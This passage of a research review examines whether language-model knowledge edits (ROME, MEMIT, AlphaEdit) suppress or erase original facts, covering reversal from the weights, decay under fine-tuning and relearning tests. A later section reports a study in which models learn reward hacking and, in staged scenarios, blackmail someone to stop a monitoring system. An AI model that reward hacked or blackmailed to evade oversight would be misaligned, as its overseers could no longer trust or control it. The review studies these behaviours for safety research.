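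They then applied the measures to models trained to forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. When scatter was greater, putting examples in the prompt was less likely to recover the knowledge (a correlation of about −0.5). The relationship could run in the opposite direction for other ways of recovering it, so scatter is not a general measure of how much knowledge remains. Scatter also describes a subject covered by dozens of questions, so it can't show whether a model has lost one fact about a person it otherwise knows well.

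For single edits, the same idea would work with the logit lens. A researcher could invent an actress with a French name, confirm that the model has no information about her, and apply the same edit to her and to Danielle Darrieux, setting each one's mother tongue to English. If "French" rose equally high in the middle layers for both, the name and the type of question would explain the reading. If it rose higher for Darrieux, and removing that difference from the hidden state made "French" less likely to return as the answer, that would be evidence that something from pretraining remained and affected the model's answers.

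## Restoring the original answer by changing the edited weights

Changing a hidden state affects one prompt at a time. Several groups have instead changed the weights that an edit altered, then checked whether the model returned to its original answer. How much this shows about what the edited model still encoded depends on the information the researchers supplied. For example, putting back a saved copy of the original weights undoes the edit exactly, but shows nothing about what the edited model still encoded.

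Restoring the original answer with a second edit does not show that any trace of it survived the first, because ROME can install answers that a model never learned. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, undid ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with a second, inverse edit. They count a change as reversible if the model afterwards behaves like the unedited one on the fact, its paraphrases, neighbouring facts and ordinary text, even if the weights differ. Both edits usually left the model stable, apart from rare collapses under ROME.

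### The algebra of a rank-one edit

ROME changes a single matrix, W, by adding the product of two vectors:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Here u is a column of numbers and vᵀ a row, so every row of uvᵀ is a multiple of vᵀ. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. When a key k arrives, the edited layer writes

W′k = Wk + (v·k)u

ROME scales v so that v·k is 1 for the edited key, and the layer then adds all of u. For other keys, it adds u multiplied by v·k, which Verma and colleagues measured as α for translated prompts.

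Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top row of a small matrix pushes towards Trump and the bottom row towards Biden, and that the edited key is (1, 1). The edit uses u = (9, 0) and v = (0, 1):

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row | Push for key (1, 1): Trump, Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, before the edit | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| uvᵀ, the edit | 0, 9 | 0, 0 | 9, 0 |
| W′, after the edit | 1, 9 | 3, 1 | 10, 4 |
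| Largest component of W′ | 1.45, 8.93 | 0.24, 1.45 | 10.38, 1.68 |
| W′ without that component | −0.45, 0.07 | 2.76, −0.45 | −0.38, 2.32 |

The fourth row comes from singular value decomposition, which Xie and colleagues applied to attention heads. It splits W′ into rank-one components of strength 9.16 and 2.84. The edit has a strength of 9 (the length of u times the length of v), while the strongest component of W has a strength of only 3.30. The edit therefore dominates the largest component of W′, which anyone can find from W′ alone. Removing that component leaves the layer favouring Biden by 2.7, close to the lead of 3 before the edit.

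The last row is still not W, because the removed component also contained some of W. If its direction matched v exactly, the remainder would be

W − Wv̂v̂ᵀ

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The vector u has disappeared, and so has the original matrix's response to keys along v. In a matrix with two components that is a large loss. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has up to 1,600, so losing one usually costs little.

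The method works only if the edit makes up most of the largest component of W′. With u = (2, 0), the edit would have a strength of 2, and that component would come mostly from pretraining.

### Undoing edits without the original weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this on real models. They assumed a defender has only the edited model, without a copy of W or any information about the edited fact. Using CounterFact, they made 310 separate ROME edits to each model and removed between 1 and 15 of the largest components from the edited matrix. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token then matched the unedited model's. They also measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when both assign the same probability to every token.

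| Model | Reversed, 1 component removed (%) | Reversed, 15 removed (%) | New answer remains, 15 removed (%) | KL divergence, edited | KL divergence, 15 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.10 | 93.87 | 0.97 | 6.038 | 0.009 |
| GPT-J | 32.26 | 78.71 | 2.26 | 11.567 | 0.219 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.48 | 80.00 | 6.45 | 10.068 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.94 | 62.58 | 24.52 | 8.988 | 1.534 |

The algebra explains the differences between models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in LLaMA3-8B, where the change was spread over several components.

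The reversal rate overstates how often a fact returned. For the prompt "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at", the edit had changed Qwen's answer to London. The unedited model continued with "the age of", and so did the edited model after the removal. This counts as a successful reversal, although neither model named a place. Some removals produced a third answer. One LLaMA3 edit changed the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship from Canada to Belgium, and removing 15 components produced the United States. In GPT-J, about 19% of the prompts led to neither the original token nor the edited answer.

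Removing the components did little damage. LLaMA3 models with 15 components removed did as well as the edited models on six language tasks, including judging grammar and recognising paraphrases, and their scores varied less.

Other editing methods were harder to undo. For MEMIT, the best reversal rate was 54.88% on Qwen2.5-7B and 74.77% on Mistral-7B. MEND edits lay mostly in the largest component, and removing it reversed 71% to 74% of them. For AlphaEdit, removing 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL reversed 81% of edits. In LLaMA3-8B, removing 2,162 of at most 4,096 components, more than half of each edited matrix, reversed 64%. Youssef and colleagues say so many components had to be removed because AlphaEdit restricts the direction of its changes, which keeps an edit from standing out. The model's earlier next word still came back often after these removals, which suggests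 that much of its support lies outside the removed components.

Youssef and colleagues also recovered the new answer from the edited weights. They fed the model five meaningless tokens and trained one of its layers on 600 differently edited matrices to output the answer each edit had installed. For ROME edits to relations absent from that training, this method recovered the new answer in 99.70% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 87.45% on Qwen2.5-7B. For AlphaEdit, it succeeded in fewer than 3%. These results show how prominently ROME writes the new answer into the matrix, but give no information about the original answer.

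### Undoing only some of the edits

Removing the largest components undoes any useful edits along with the harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to undo only chosen edits. They assume that the subjects and relations to restore are already known, but they don't use the original weights or answers.

They take the 256 or 512 largest components of each edited matrix and attach a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the singular vectors. A gate near 0 shrinks its entry. To obtain a target, they build a reference model by removing all of these components, then train the gates to minimise

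loss = λ₁ KL(reference, gated model) + λ₂ ‖Δh‖²

on the facts they want to undo. Here λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term, and Δh is the change that the gates cause in the edited layer's output at every token except the last token of the subject. The penalty on Δh confines the effect to the position where ROME and MEMIT act. Without it, on GPT-2 XL edited with ROME, agreement on the edits they meant to keep fell from 74% to 23%.

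In the main experiment they made 100 edits and undid 50. They tested with rephrased prompts, comparing the next token with that of the unedited model for the undone facts and with that of the edited model for the rest. As a rival method, they used AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back towards the reference model's output. The table gives agreement on CounterFact, in per cent:

| Model and editor | Undone facts, before | Undone facts, after gating | Kept edits, after gating | Kept edits, after re-editing |
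|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 21 | 96 | 74 | 85 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 33 | 84 | 84 | 96 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME | 28 | 76 | 84 | 91 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MEMIT | 21 | 59 | 55 | 77 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 26 | 50 | 57 | 79 |

Gating usually restored about as many facts as the reference model did, but on LLaMA3-8B edited with MEMIT it also disturbed nearly half of the edits it was meant to keep. Jiang and colleagues say that their method preserves those edits better than re-editing does. That holds for most of their ZsRE results, such as ROME on GPT-2 XL, where their method preserved 77% and re-editing 47%, but on CounterFact re-editing preserved more in every row of the table. Undoing one edit at a time disturbed fewer of the other edits, leaving 92.73% of them unchanged on LLaMA3-8B edited with SimIE, a variant of ROME for long series of edits.

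Because the gates learn from the reference model, the result can't provide stronger evidence of survival than that model does, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. Their experiment does show that 100 edits in one matrix remain partly separable, so a user doesn't have to accept or remove them all together.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether different edits depend on the same weights. They trained binary masks, which are grids of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. A one keeps the corresponding weight and a zero deletes it. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits to facts from ten CounterFact relations and trained a single mask on all 3,000 edited matrices. They then tested it on 1,700 held-out edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on another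 1,000 edits.

The researchers trained the mask to keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model, delete no more than about 10% of the weights, and make the original answer at least e³ (about 20) times as probable as the new one. This required the unedited model and the original answers, but only for the training edits.

The table gives the share of edits after which the masked model preferred the original answer to the new one, and the share of held-out edits on which its most probable token matched the unedited model's. The last column is perplexity on Wikipedia text; lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

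| Editor and model | Weights deleted | Prefers original, training | Prefers original, held-out | Same top token, held-out | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.80, 44.51, 25.68 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.46, 9.59, 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.43, 8.07, 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.80, 17.90, 19.00 |
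| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.46, 10.78, 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.43, 7.66, 7.74 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, masking deleted 4.5% of the weights in one layer, or 0.9% of all the weights that MEMIT edited.

As in the cross-language comparisons, chance on the preference score is about 50%. The score also has a ceiling, since unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the original answer on only about 78% of CounterFact facts in Meng and colleagues' tests. The mask's 82% comes from a different sample, but it suggests that the mask restored about as much preference for the original answer as the unedited model had, perhaps slightly more because its training rewarded a wide gap.

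The training and held-out edits covered the same ten relations and drew on only about 200 distinct original answers each, so a mask could have learned to favour common answers. When Holmov and colleagues applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten other relations, the preference for the original answer was 77% on GPT-2 XL but 59% on LLaMA-3.2. The GPT-2 XL result makes such a bias unlikely, but the LLaMA-3.2 figure isn't far above chance.

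### Which weights the mask deletes

In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the weights that the mask deleted were among those that ROME had changed most, and the average change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask therefore didn't delete exactly what ROME had added. Setting a weight to zero also removes its pretrained value, so the mask mostly removes pretrained weights. It may partly counteract edits by damaging a route that they use, rather than by subtracting the edits themselves. That would also explain why masking raised perplexity for both methods on LLaMA-3.2.

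For comparison, Holmov and colleagues deleted weights by simple rules. Setting the 30% of weights with the largest changes to zero restored the preference for the original answer in over 90% of cases. Unlike the finished mask, this rule requires the original weights. Rules that deleted whole columns restored the preference in 90% of cases only after removing 90% to 100% of the matrix. If the removed weights are set to zero, that leaves almost nothing of the edited matrix, so the preference must come from the rest of the model.

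The researchers also made new ROME edits while the mask was active, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of the edits succeeded without them, and ROME uses a fixed formula to change a single matrix, so it can do little to compensate for the masked weights. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is due to these particular weights.

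### The attention account

Holmov and colleagues argue that later layers attend too heavily to the edited layer's strong signal. To support this, they used the logit lens to measure how much each part of the model added to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME edited added 4.55 for the new answer, about 35 times the 0.13 it added for original answers before the edit. Attention contributions in later layers then rose steeply. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's own signal grew only modestly, but attention in layers 19 to 21 added far more than before. Contributions from later feed-forward blocks looked broadly similar for original and new answers.

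The masked models fit this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the spike at the edited layer vanished and later attention contributions shrank. In LLaMA-3.2, the late attention spike and the feed-forward spike that had followed it both disappeared.

These measurements don't separate stronger attention from a stronger signal. An attention head multiplies what it reads from each token by a weight. If the edited layer writes a vector that pushes much harder towards "Trump", a head that attends to the same tokens as before will carry a much larger push to the end of the prompt. A researcher could test this by holding every head's attention weights at their values from the unedited model while keeping the edited layer. If the model still answered "Trump", the stronger signal would be enough on its own. In both cases the signal for "Trump" would outweigh the original answer, so the case for suppression doesn't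 depend on stronger attention.

Another problem with the LLaMA-3.2 evidence is that new answers had an average probability of about 0.02% after ROME edits, compared with 87% in GPT-2 XL. By that measure, the edited LLaMA-3.2 model would almost never write the new answer, so its preference scores compare two very improbable words. The share of matching top tokens is the safer figure for this model.

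### What the return of the original answer establishes

If a mask restores original answers for facts outside its training, the information must have been in the edited model, because the mask was fixed before the test and has no entry for any particular subject. The same reasoning applies to Youssef and colleagues' procedure, which uses no training facts. For ROME and MEMIT, this is better evidence of suppression than the original answer returning after a context prefix, because here nothing in the prompt supplies the answer.

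Some of the original information should survive an edit, because these editors change only a small part of the model. ROME changes one matrix in one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and MEMIT changes five layers. Even an edited matrix is the old one with something added. The experiments are informative mainly because they show that what remains is often enough to produce the original answer.

Undoing an edit also restores guesses, so a model that says "French" again after masking may only have gone back to guessing from the actress's name. The studies compare masked or repaired models with the unedited model. That is the right comparison for judging repair, but it doesn't show whether the model has recovered a stored fact or a guess. To count as evidence of a stored fact, "French" would have to return more often for Danielle Darrieux than for an invented actress with a French name.

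The results may not carry over to fine-tuning or SDF, which can change many layers at once. In the toy calculation for the presidential edit, the other layers still add 2 to Biden's logit after a ROME edit. Training on 40,000 documents could reduce what those layers add, and then no deletion at a single layer would bring Biden back. AlphaEdit shows that a change can be hard to remove when it doesn't stand out from the pretrained weights. Holmov and colleagues leave AlphaEdit and MEND to future work.

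Researchers could repeat the mask experiment with SDF. They could implant many false claims in separate copies of a model, train one mask across all the changed layers on some of the copies, and test it on claims not used to train it. Success would show that the original answers had survived SDF too. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the original answers might be gone, or different claims might not share a small set of weights.

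## What further training does to an overwritten answer

Youssef et al. and Holmov et al. deliberately changed edited weights to restore the original answer. Most edited models will instead go through further training for unrelated reasons, such as to follow instructions better. This training changes the weights that produce the new answer, even if it never mentions the overwritten fact. Relearning tests, which briefly train a model to recover removed knowledge, are a separate kind of experiment.

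Suppose that, in the toy calculation for the presidential edit, unrelated training weakens the edited layer's push towards Trump from 5 to 1.5. The first model, whose other layers still favour Biden by 2, answers Biden again. The second model, whose other layers favour Trump, still answers Trump even if the edited layer's push disappears. So if an edit only suppressed the original answer, that answer should return as the edit fades, provided that the training leaves the other layers roughly unchanged.

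### How much edits decay

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used MEMIT or AlphaEdit to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to each open model. They then trained the edited models on 170,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that test common sense and elementary science. This training either changed all the weights or used LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of each weight matrix separately. They also tested a DeepSeek model, but editing worked so poorly on it that further training had little to undo.

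On ZsRE, efficacy fell on average by 38% of its starting value after training on all weights, and by 29% to 30% after LoRA or DoRA. These are the CounterFact results for 100 edits per model, in per cent:

| Model and editor | Before further training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
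| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 97 | 83 | 82 | 97 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 100 | 96 | 98 | 19 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 100 | 94 | 97 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 100 | 66 | 61 | 48 |

GPT-J kept nearly every edit. Edits usually decayed more when there were more of them. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered efficacy from 87.43% to 37.90%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's, although this doesn't hold in every row of their results. Youssef and colleagues also had the most trouble removing AlphaEdit's changes from the weights, so edits that are hard to remove deliberately may still decay easily under further training.

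After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning cut efficacy from 96.63% to 66.52% on ZsRE but only from 99.10% to 94.34% on CounterFact. ZsRE counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, while CounterFact requires only that it be more probable than the original answer. The gap therefore suggests that many new answers stop being the top choice but remain more probable than the original, although the two datasets also contain different facts.

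Two results in the table look like exceptions. After training on all weights, GPT-2 XL preferred AlphaEdit's new answers in only 19% of cases. Meng and colleagues measured 22.2% for the unedited model, so GPT-2 XL seems to have returned to its old preferences, as suppression predicts. But the same training did not affect MEMIT's edits to the same model, and the scores for 1,000 and 10,000 AlphaEdit edits are both exactly 21.92%. An error, such as starting the training from the unedited weights, could produce the same pattern.

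In five of the six CounterFact tests, Llama 2 scored between 47% and 49% after training on all weights, whichever editor had made the changes. The sixth figure duplicates one from ZsRE. Before editing, Llama 2 preferred the new answer in 20% of cases. A score near 50% is chance level, so broad forgetting explains this result better than a return of the original answers. A researcher could check this by giving an unedited Llama 2 the same training and seeing whether it also scores near 50%.

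### Which answer takes over

These scores don't show what a model writes once an edit has decayed. Cheng and colleagues didn't count how often it gives the original answer and how often a third one. They print three examples of edits that further training erased:

- An edit changed the origin of the television programme *Savdhaan India @ 11* from India to Poland. After training, the model answered India, the original answer.
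- An edit moved the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia. After training, the model answered London.
- An edit placed the lichen family Ramalinaceae in the order Lecanorales, where the unedited model had said Lamiales. After training, the model repeated "Ramalinaceae" from the question.

Only the first example could be a case of resurfacing, and even there the model could have copied "India" from the programme's title. Cheng and colleagues picked the examples by hand, so one in three is not an estimate of how often original answers return. They think a model often falls back on a more common word of the same kind.

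They also introduce the Edit Flip Ratio, the share of edits that succeeded at first and failed after further training. It doesn't show whether a failed edit returned to the original answer or changed to a third one either, and its values are inconsistent with the efficacy scores. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, the ratio after LoRA is 22.39%, but efficacy fell by only 4.76 points. Fewer than 1% of those edits had failed before LoRA, so newly successful edits can't explain the gap, and the two figures can't both use the same definition of success.

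When a new answer disappears from the output, the edit may still be present in the weights. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites studies in which behaviour that seemed lost after fine-tuning came back when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data, or when researchers added a meaningless suffix. Cheng and colleagues found a few edits whose new answers appeared only after further training. When asked for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, one edited model answered "United States". After training on unrelated questions, it gave the new answer, "English". Cheng and colleagues point out that "English" is a very common word, so the training may just have made it a more likely guess.

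### Edited facts and facts from pretraining

The decay of edits under unrelated training is specific to editing only if facts from pretraining decay less under the same training. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared the two using 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 to leave unedited. The two sets shared no subjects, relations or objects, and included only facts for which the unedited model's top answer was correct and led the next candidate by at least 10 percentage points. Before editing, the average probability of the correct answer in Llama3-8B was 46.7% for the facts to be edited and 47.3% for the others. In GPT-2 XL, the averages were 40.7% and 40.9%.

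The editors were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a second network to compute weight changes. Wen and Zhang trained the edited GPT-2 XL models on one of four kinds of data: web pages, CounterFact-style facts that the model had not known, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or instructions with good responses. They removed training text that shared content words with the test prompts or their true answers, so the training could not simply teach the original answers again. For Llama3-8B they used only the instructions. The table gives the share of facts each model still answered as before, in per cent:

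| Facts | ROME | Fine-tuning of one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 37.4 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| From pretraining | 82.4 | 83.1 | 81.7 |

Further training removed nearly a fifth of MALMEN's edits but almost none of the pretrained facts. The edits seem to last as well as pretrained facts because the two sets started from different levels. Every edit succeeded at first, so the edited facts started at 100%, but Wen and Zhang's editing had already lowered the pretrained facts to about 80%. It isn't clear why editing removed a fifth of these unrelated facts, since ROME lowered locality by less than three points in Meng and colleagues' tests.

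In GPT-2 XL, ROME's new answers faded faster in further training than the pretrained answers, even though ROME had given them an average probability above 99%, compared with around 60% for the pretrained answers. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining teaches a fact through many different sentences and spreads it over many layers, whereas an edit depends on one phrasing and a few layers. ROME's edits survived better when the later training data had the same short format as the edited prompts than they did on the other three kinds of data.

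The sets match in how well the model knew the facts before editing, but they differ in more than how the model learned the answers. The edited answers are false and the pretrained ones are true, so the rest of the model's knowledge may work against the edits. A researcher could separate these causes by using ROME to install true facts that the model had never learned. If those faded just as fast, the decay could be explained without falsehood or competition from an original answer.

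### Why a third answer can hide the original

Wen and Zhang did track what took the place of the new answers. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, they trained on web pages and divided the model's next-word probability among the new answer, the original answer, related terms (such as other countries, when the answer is a country) and everything else. The new answer fell quickly, related terms rose, and the original stayed low. They conclude that ROME is good at erasing the earlier knowledge. In their example, an edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple:

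| Stage | Most probable words after the prompt |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 25.8%, Nokia 20.1%, "the" 10.7% |
| After the edit | Apple 99.2%, Nokia 0.4%, Google 0.1% |
| After 0.8 passes through the web pages | Intel 18.3%, Apple 12.6%, IBM 5.6% |
| After 2 passes | Intel 24.7%, Nokia 14.7%, Google 8.0% |

This is the best available count of what replaces a decayed edit, and it is evidence against resurfacing. The evidence for erasure is weaker. The combined probability of many related terms can easily exceed the probability of one original answer. The Microsoft example is also a poor test of a well-known fact, because Microsoft led Nokia by less than six points before the edit, a smaller lead than Wen and Zhang required for their own dataset.

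Youssef and colleagues' results point the other way, because removing one component from the matrix that ROME had edited usually brought back GPT-2 XL's earlier next word. Much of what supported the original answers must therefore have survived the edit. Further training might destroy that support, or it might leave part of the edit in place, which would keep the original answers from returning.

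A toy example with invented numbers shows how a remainder of the edit could do this. Suppose the edit that makes Trump president also pushes somewhat towards other presidents, because the model represents them similarly. Further training then weakens the part specific to Trump:

| State of the model | Logits: Trump, Biden, Obama | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0, 2, 0 | Biden |
| After the edit | 5, 2, 3 | Trump |
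| After unrelated training | 1.5, 2, 3 | Obama |
| After removal of what is left of the edit | 0, 2, 0 | Biden |

In the third row, the model gives a third answer even though the support for Biden hasn't changed. Researchers could test for this by applying Youssef and colleagues' procedure to Wen and Zhang's models after the web training. If removing the largest component brought back "Microsoft", the decayed edit would have been hiding that answer.

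### Freezing the edited layers

Edits last longer if later training doesn't touch the layers that hold them. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and then trained only the layers beyond the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. More edits survived when the trained layers began later in the model. When only the layers after the 40th changed, the model retained edited facts as reliably as pretrained ones. In a second experiment they edited layer 10 and trained five consecutive layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five were centred on layer 10. The choice of layers made little difference to how well the model retained pretrained facts.

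Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2 with AlphaEdit edits. Efficacy after 100 edits was 98% when they trained all layers with DoRA, 66% when they trained only the edited layers and 72% when they trained only the others. After 1,000 edits the figures were 90.55%, 57.80% and 60.30%. They infer that edited knowledge is spread across the network. However, their main results give 98% and 90.55% for GPT-2 XL, and 61% and 56.90% for Llama 2. With the lower figures, efficacy was 11 points higher after 100 edits, and 3.4 points higher after 1,000, when they left the edited layers alone than when they trained all layers. This agrees with Wen and Zhang, though the benefit is small.

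Freezing also limits what the model can learn afterwards, and Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same training target. On whether edits survive further training, these experiments mainly show where the new answer is stored. Freezing the edited layer can preserve the new answer, but it doesn't make the edit any more of a replacement for the original.

### An implanted attitude and what the model learns next

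Further training can also show how a model uses what it appears to believe. Jose and Stastny (2026) studied this with SDF in *Shallow Beliefs*, though they tried to change an attitude toward reward hacking rather than a fact. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a training task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program may make it exit before the tests run, so that no test can fail.

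Earlier studies found that models that learn reward hacking through reinforcement learning (which strengthens whatever earns a reward) can also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as deceiving users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny presume that pretraining links reward hacking with broader misconduct, so learning to reward hack moves a model towards other kinds of misconduct too. To reduce it, a technique called inoculation prompting adds a statement to the training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit the tests, but it misbehaves far less in other ways.

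Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. Afterwards the model endorsed this view of reward hacking when asked directly, in related tasks, after a warning that its training had been false, and in a debate with another model. It also rated examples of reward hacking more favourably.

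They then put this model and the unmodified Llama through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the way to pass was to exploit the scoring (reward hacking). Both models learned to do so almost every time. The misalignment score averages eight measures from conversations with an automated auditor and two from staged scenarios in which the model can blackmail somebody to stop a monitoring system or can frame a colleague. The models trained on documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, and those trained without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five. Inoculation prompts kept scores close to those of models that never learned to reward hack.

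Part of this gap existed before reinforcement learning. The documents alone raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons Jose and Stastny couldn't establish. Without that scenario, the documents raised the average only from 0.265 to 0.298. Reinforcement learning on exploitable tests then raised this average by 0.134, to 0.432, in the model trained on the documents, and by 0.033 in the unmodified model. When Jose and Stastny repaired the tests so that no exploit worked, the same training raised the document-trained model's average by only 0.036. Most of the 0.134 increase therefore came from learning to reward hack.

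A second experiment used about 19,000 documents written to claim that AI systems which reward hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Llama had no such association beforehand, and reward hacking alone barely changed its ethical answers. After training on the documents and then learning to reward hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. SDF could therefore shape what the model learned next when pretraining had taught it nothing that conflicted. This resembles Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanted claims about events after the knowledge cutoff looked most like genuine knowledge.

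Jose and Stastny's explanation is that SDF at this scale can add an association but can't override an established one, because pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. It is easier to change what a model says about a subject than what it associates with that subject. They add that the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and misconduct, which would explain why scores were higher than the unmodified model's. If the old association had merely survived, the scores should have been about the same.

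Two features of the documents could lead to this. First, the sample essay that Jose and Stastny print begins with the old view, describing a game-playing agent's exploit as a warning, before it presents the new one. Second, the essay praises systems that find loopholes and report them, whereas the reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using loopholes whether or not it reported them, so the model's own behaviour was still misconduct by the essay's standard. The model's favourable ratings of similar solutions count against this second possibility. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that a corpus about the specific exploits might have worked better, and that they tested only one model and one set of tasks.

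### Comparing the three designs

Each of these studies can detect a different way that an original answer survives. Cheng and colleagues' CounterFact scores would show if the original answer became more probable than the new one, even if the model never wrote it. Wen and Zhang's word probabilities would show the original answer returning to the output, which rarely happened. Jose and Stastny's method measures whether an old association still guides later learning even though the model's stated view has changed, so it doesn't require the original answer to return.

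The first two designs depend on the edit wearing off, so they provide no evidence either way if it holds. Giving an unedited copy of the model the same training would show how much of the original knowledge the training itself destroys, and including edits about invented people would control for guessing.

Nobody has yet applied the third design to an overwritten fact. A researcher could edit Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, train the model to praise her, and measure whether the praise spreads more to French or English speakers. If it spread more to French speakers while the model still gave her mother tongue as English, the original link would still be affecting what the model learns. Other facts the model learned about her, such as her French films, could have the same effect, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with an actress whose career the model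 has learned about but whose mother tongue it has not.

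## Relearning tests and models trained from scratch

In a relearning test, a researcher might overwrite the heads of state of 100 countries in a model, train it briefly on the original answers for 80 of the countries, and then ask about the other 20. If the model gives the original answers for those 20, its weights must have kept them, because the brief training didn't include them. Edits also decay under unrelated training, but in a relearning test the researcher chooses training data to bring the original answers back.

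The test works only if the 20 answers are not in the training data and cannot be inferred from it. A model trained on "The President of the United States is Joe Biden" will soon answer Biden even if it had kept no knowledge of him. Some researchers do train on the tested fact and count the steps the model needs to learn it, because they expect a model to relearn a fact faster if it still encodes it. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps a model that never learned the fact would need.

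### Training on some facts and testing others

Most relearning tests come from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model without installing a new answer. The held-out design comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Deeb and Roger made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. They chose facts that give little information about one another, such as when Juan Carlos became king of Spain and when Pac-Man came out.

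They tried three ways of unlearning:

- Gradient difference increases the model's error on the unwanted facts and decreases it on other text.
- RMU disturbs the hidden states in some layers when the prompt concerns the unwanted subject.
- Random incorrect answer (RIA) trains the model on sentences that state the wrong options of a multiple-choice question as if they were true.

RIA is the closest to overwriting. For unlearning they used plain sentences, and for retraining and testing they used multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

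recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts. On historical dates, exam questions and questions about hazardous biology and computer security, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not help much. When they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

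Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so even a model that guessed every answer would have a recovery rate well above zero. If the original model scored a hypothetical 60%, that rate would be 42%. A rate of 88% is far higher, so most of the original answers had survived.

The result changed when the facts came from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger generated random names with random birth years, taught them to the model and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for gradient difference and RIA. As a control for this dataset, they took a Llama model that had never seen the birth years and trained it on four fifths of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, slightly above chance, perhaps because they reported the best result from many training settings. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below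 35% is hardly better than this control, so gradient difference and RIA may really have removed them.

Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could find hidden birthdays by building a model that was sure to contain them. They taught it the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while freezing the first half, where the knowledge was. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test can therefore recover hidden facts of this kind, at least when the changes that hide them are confined to a single block of layers.

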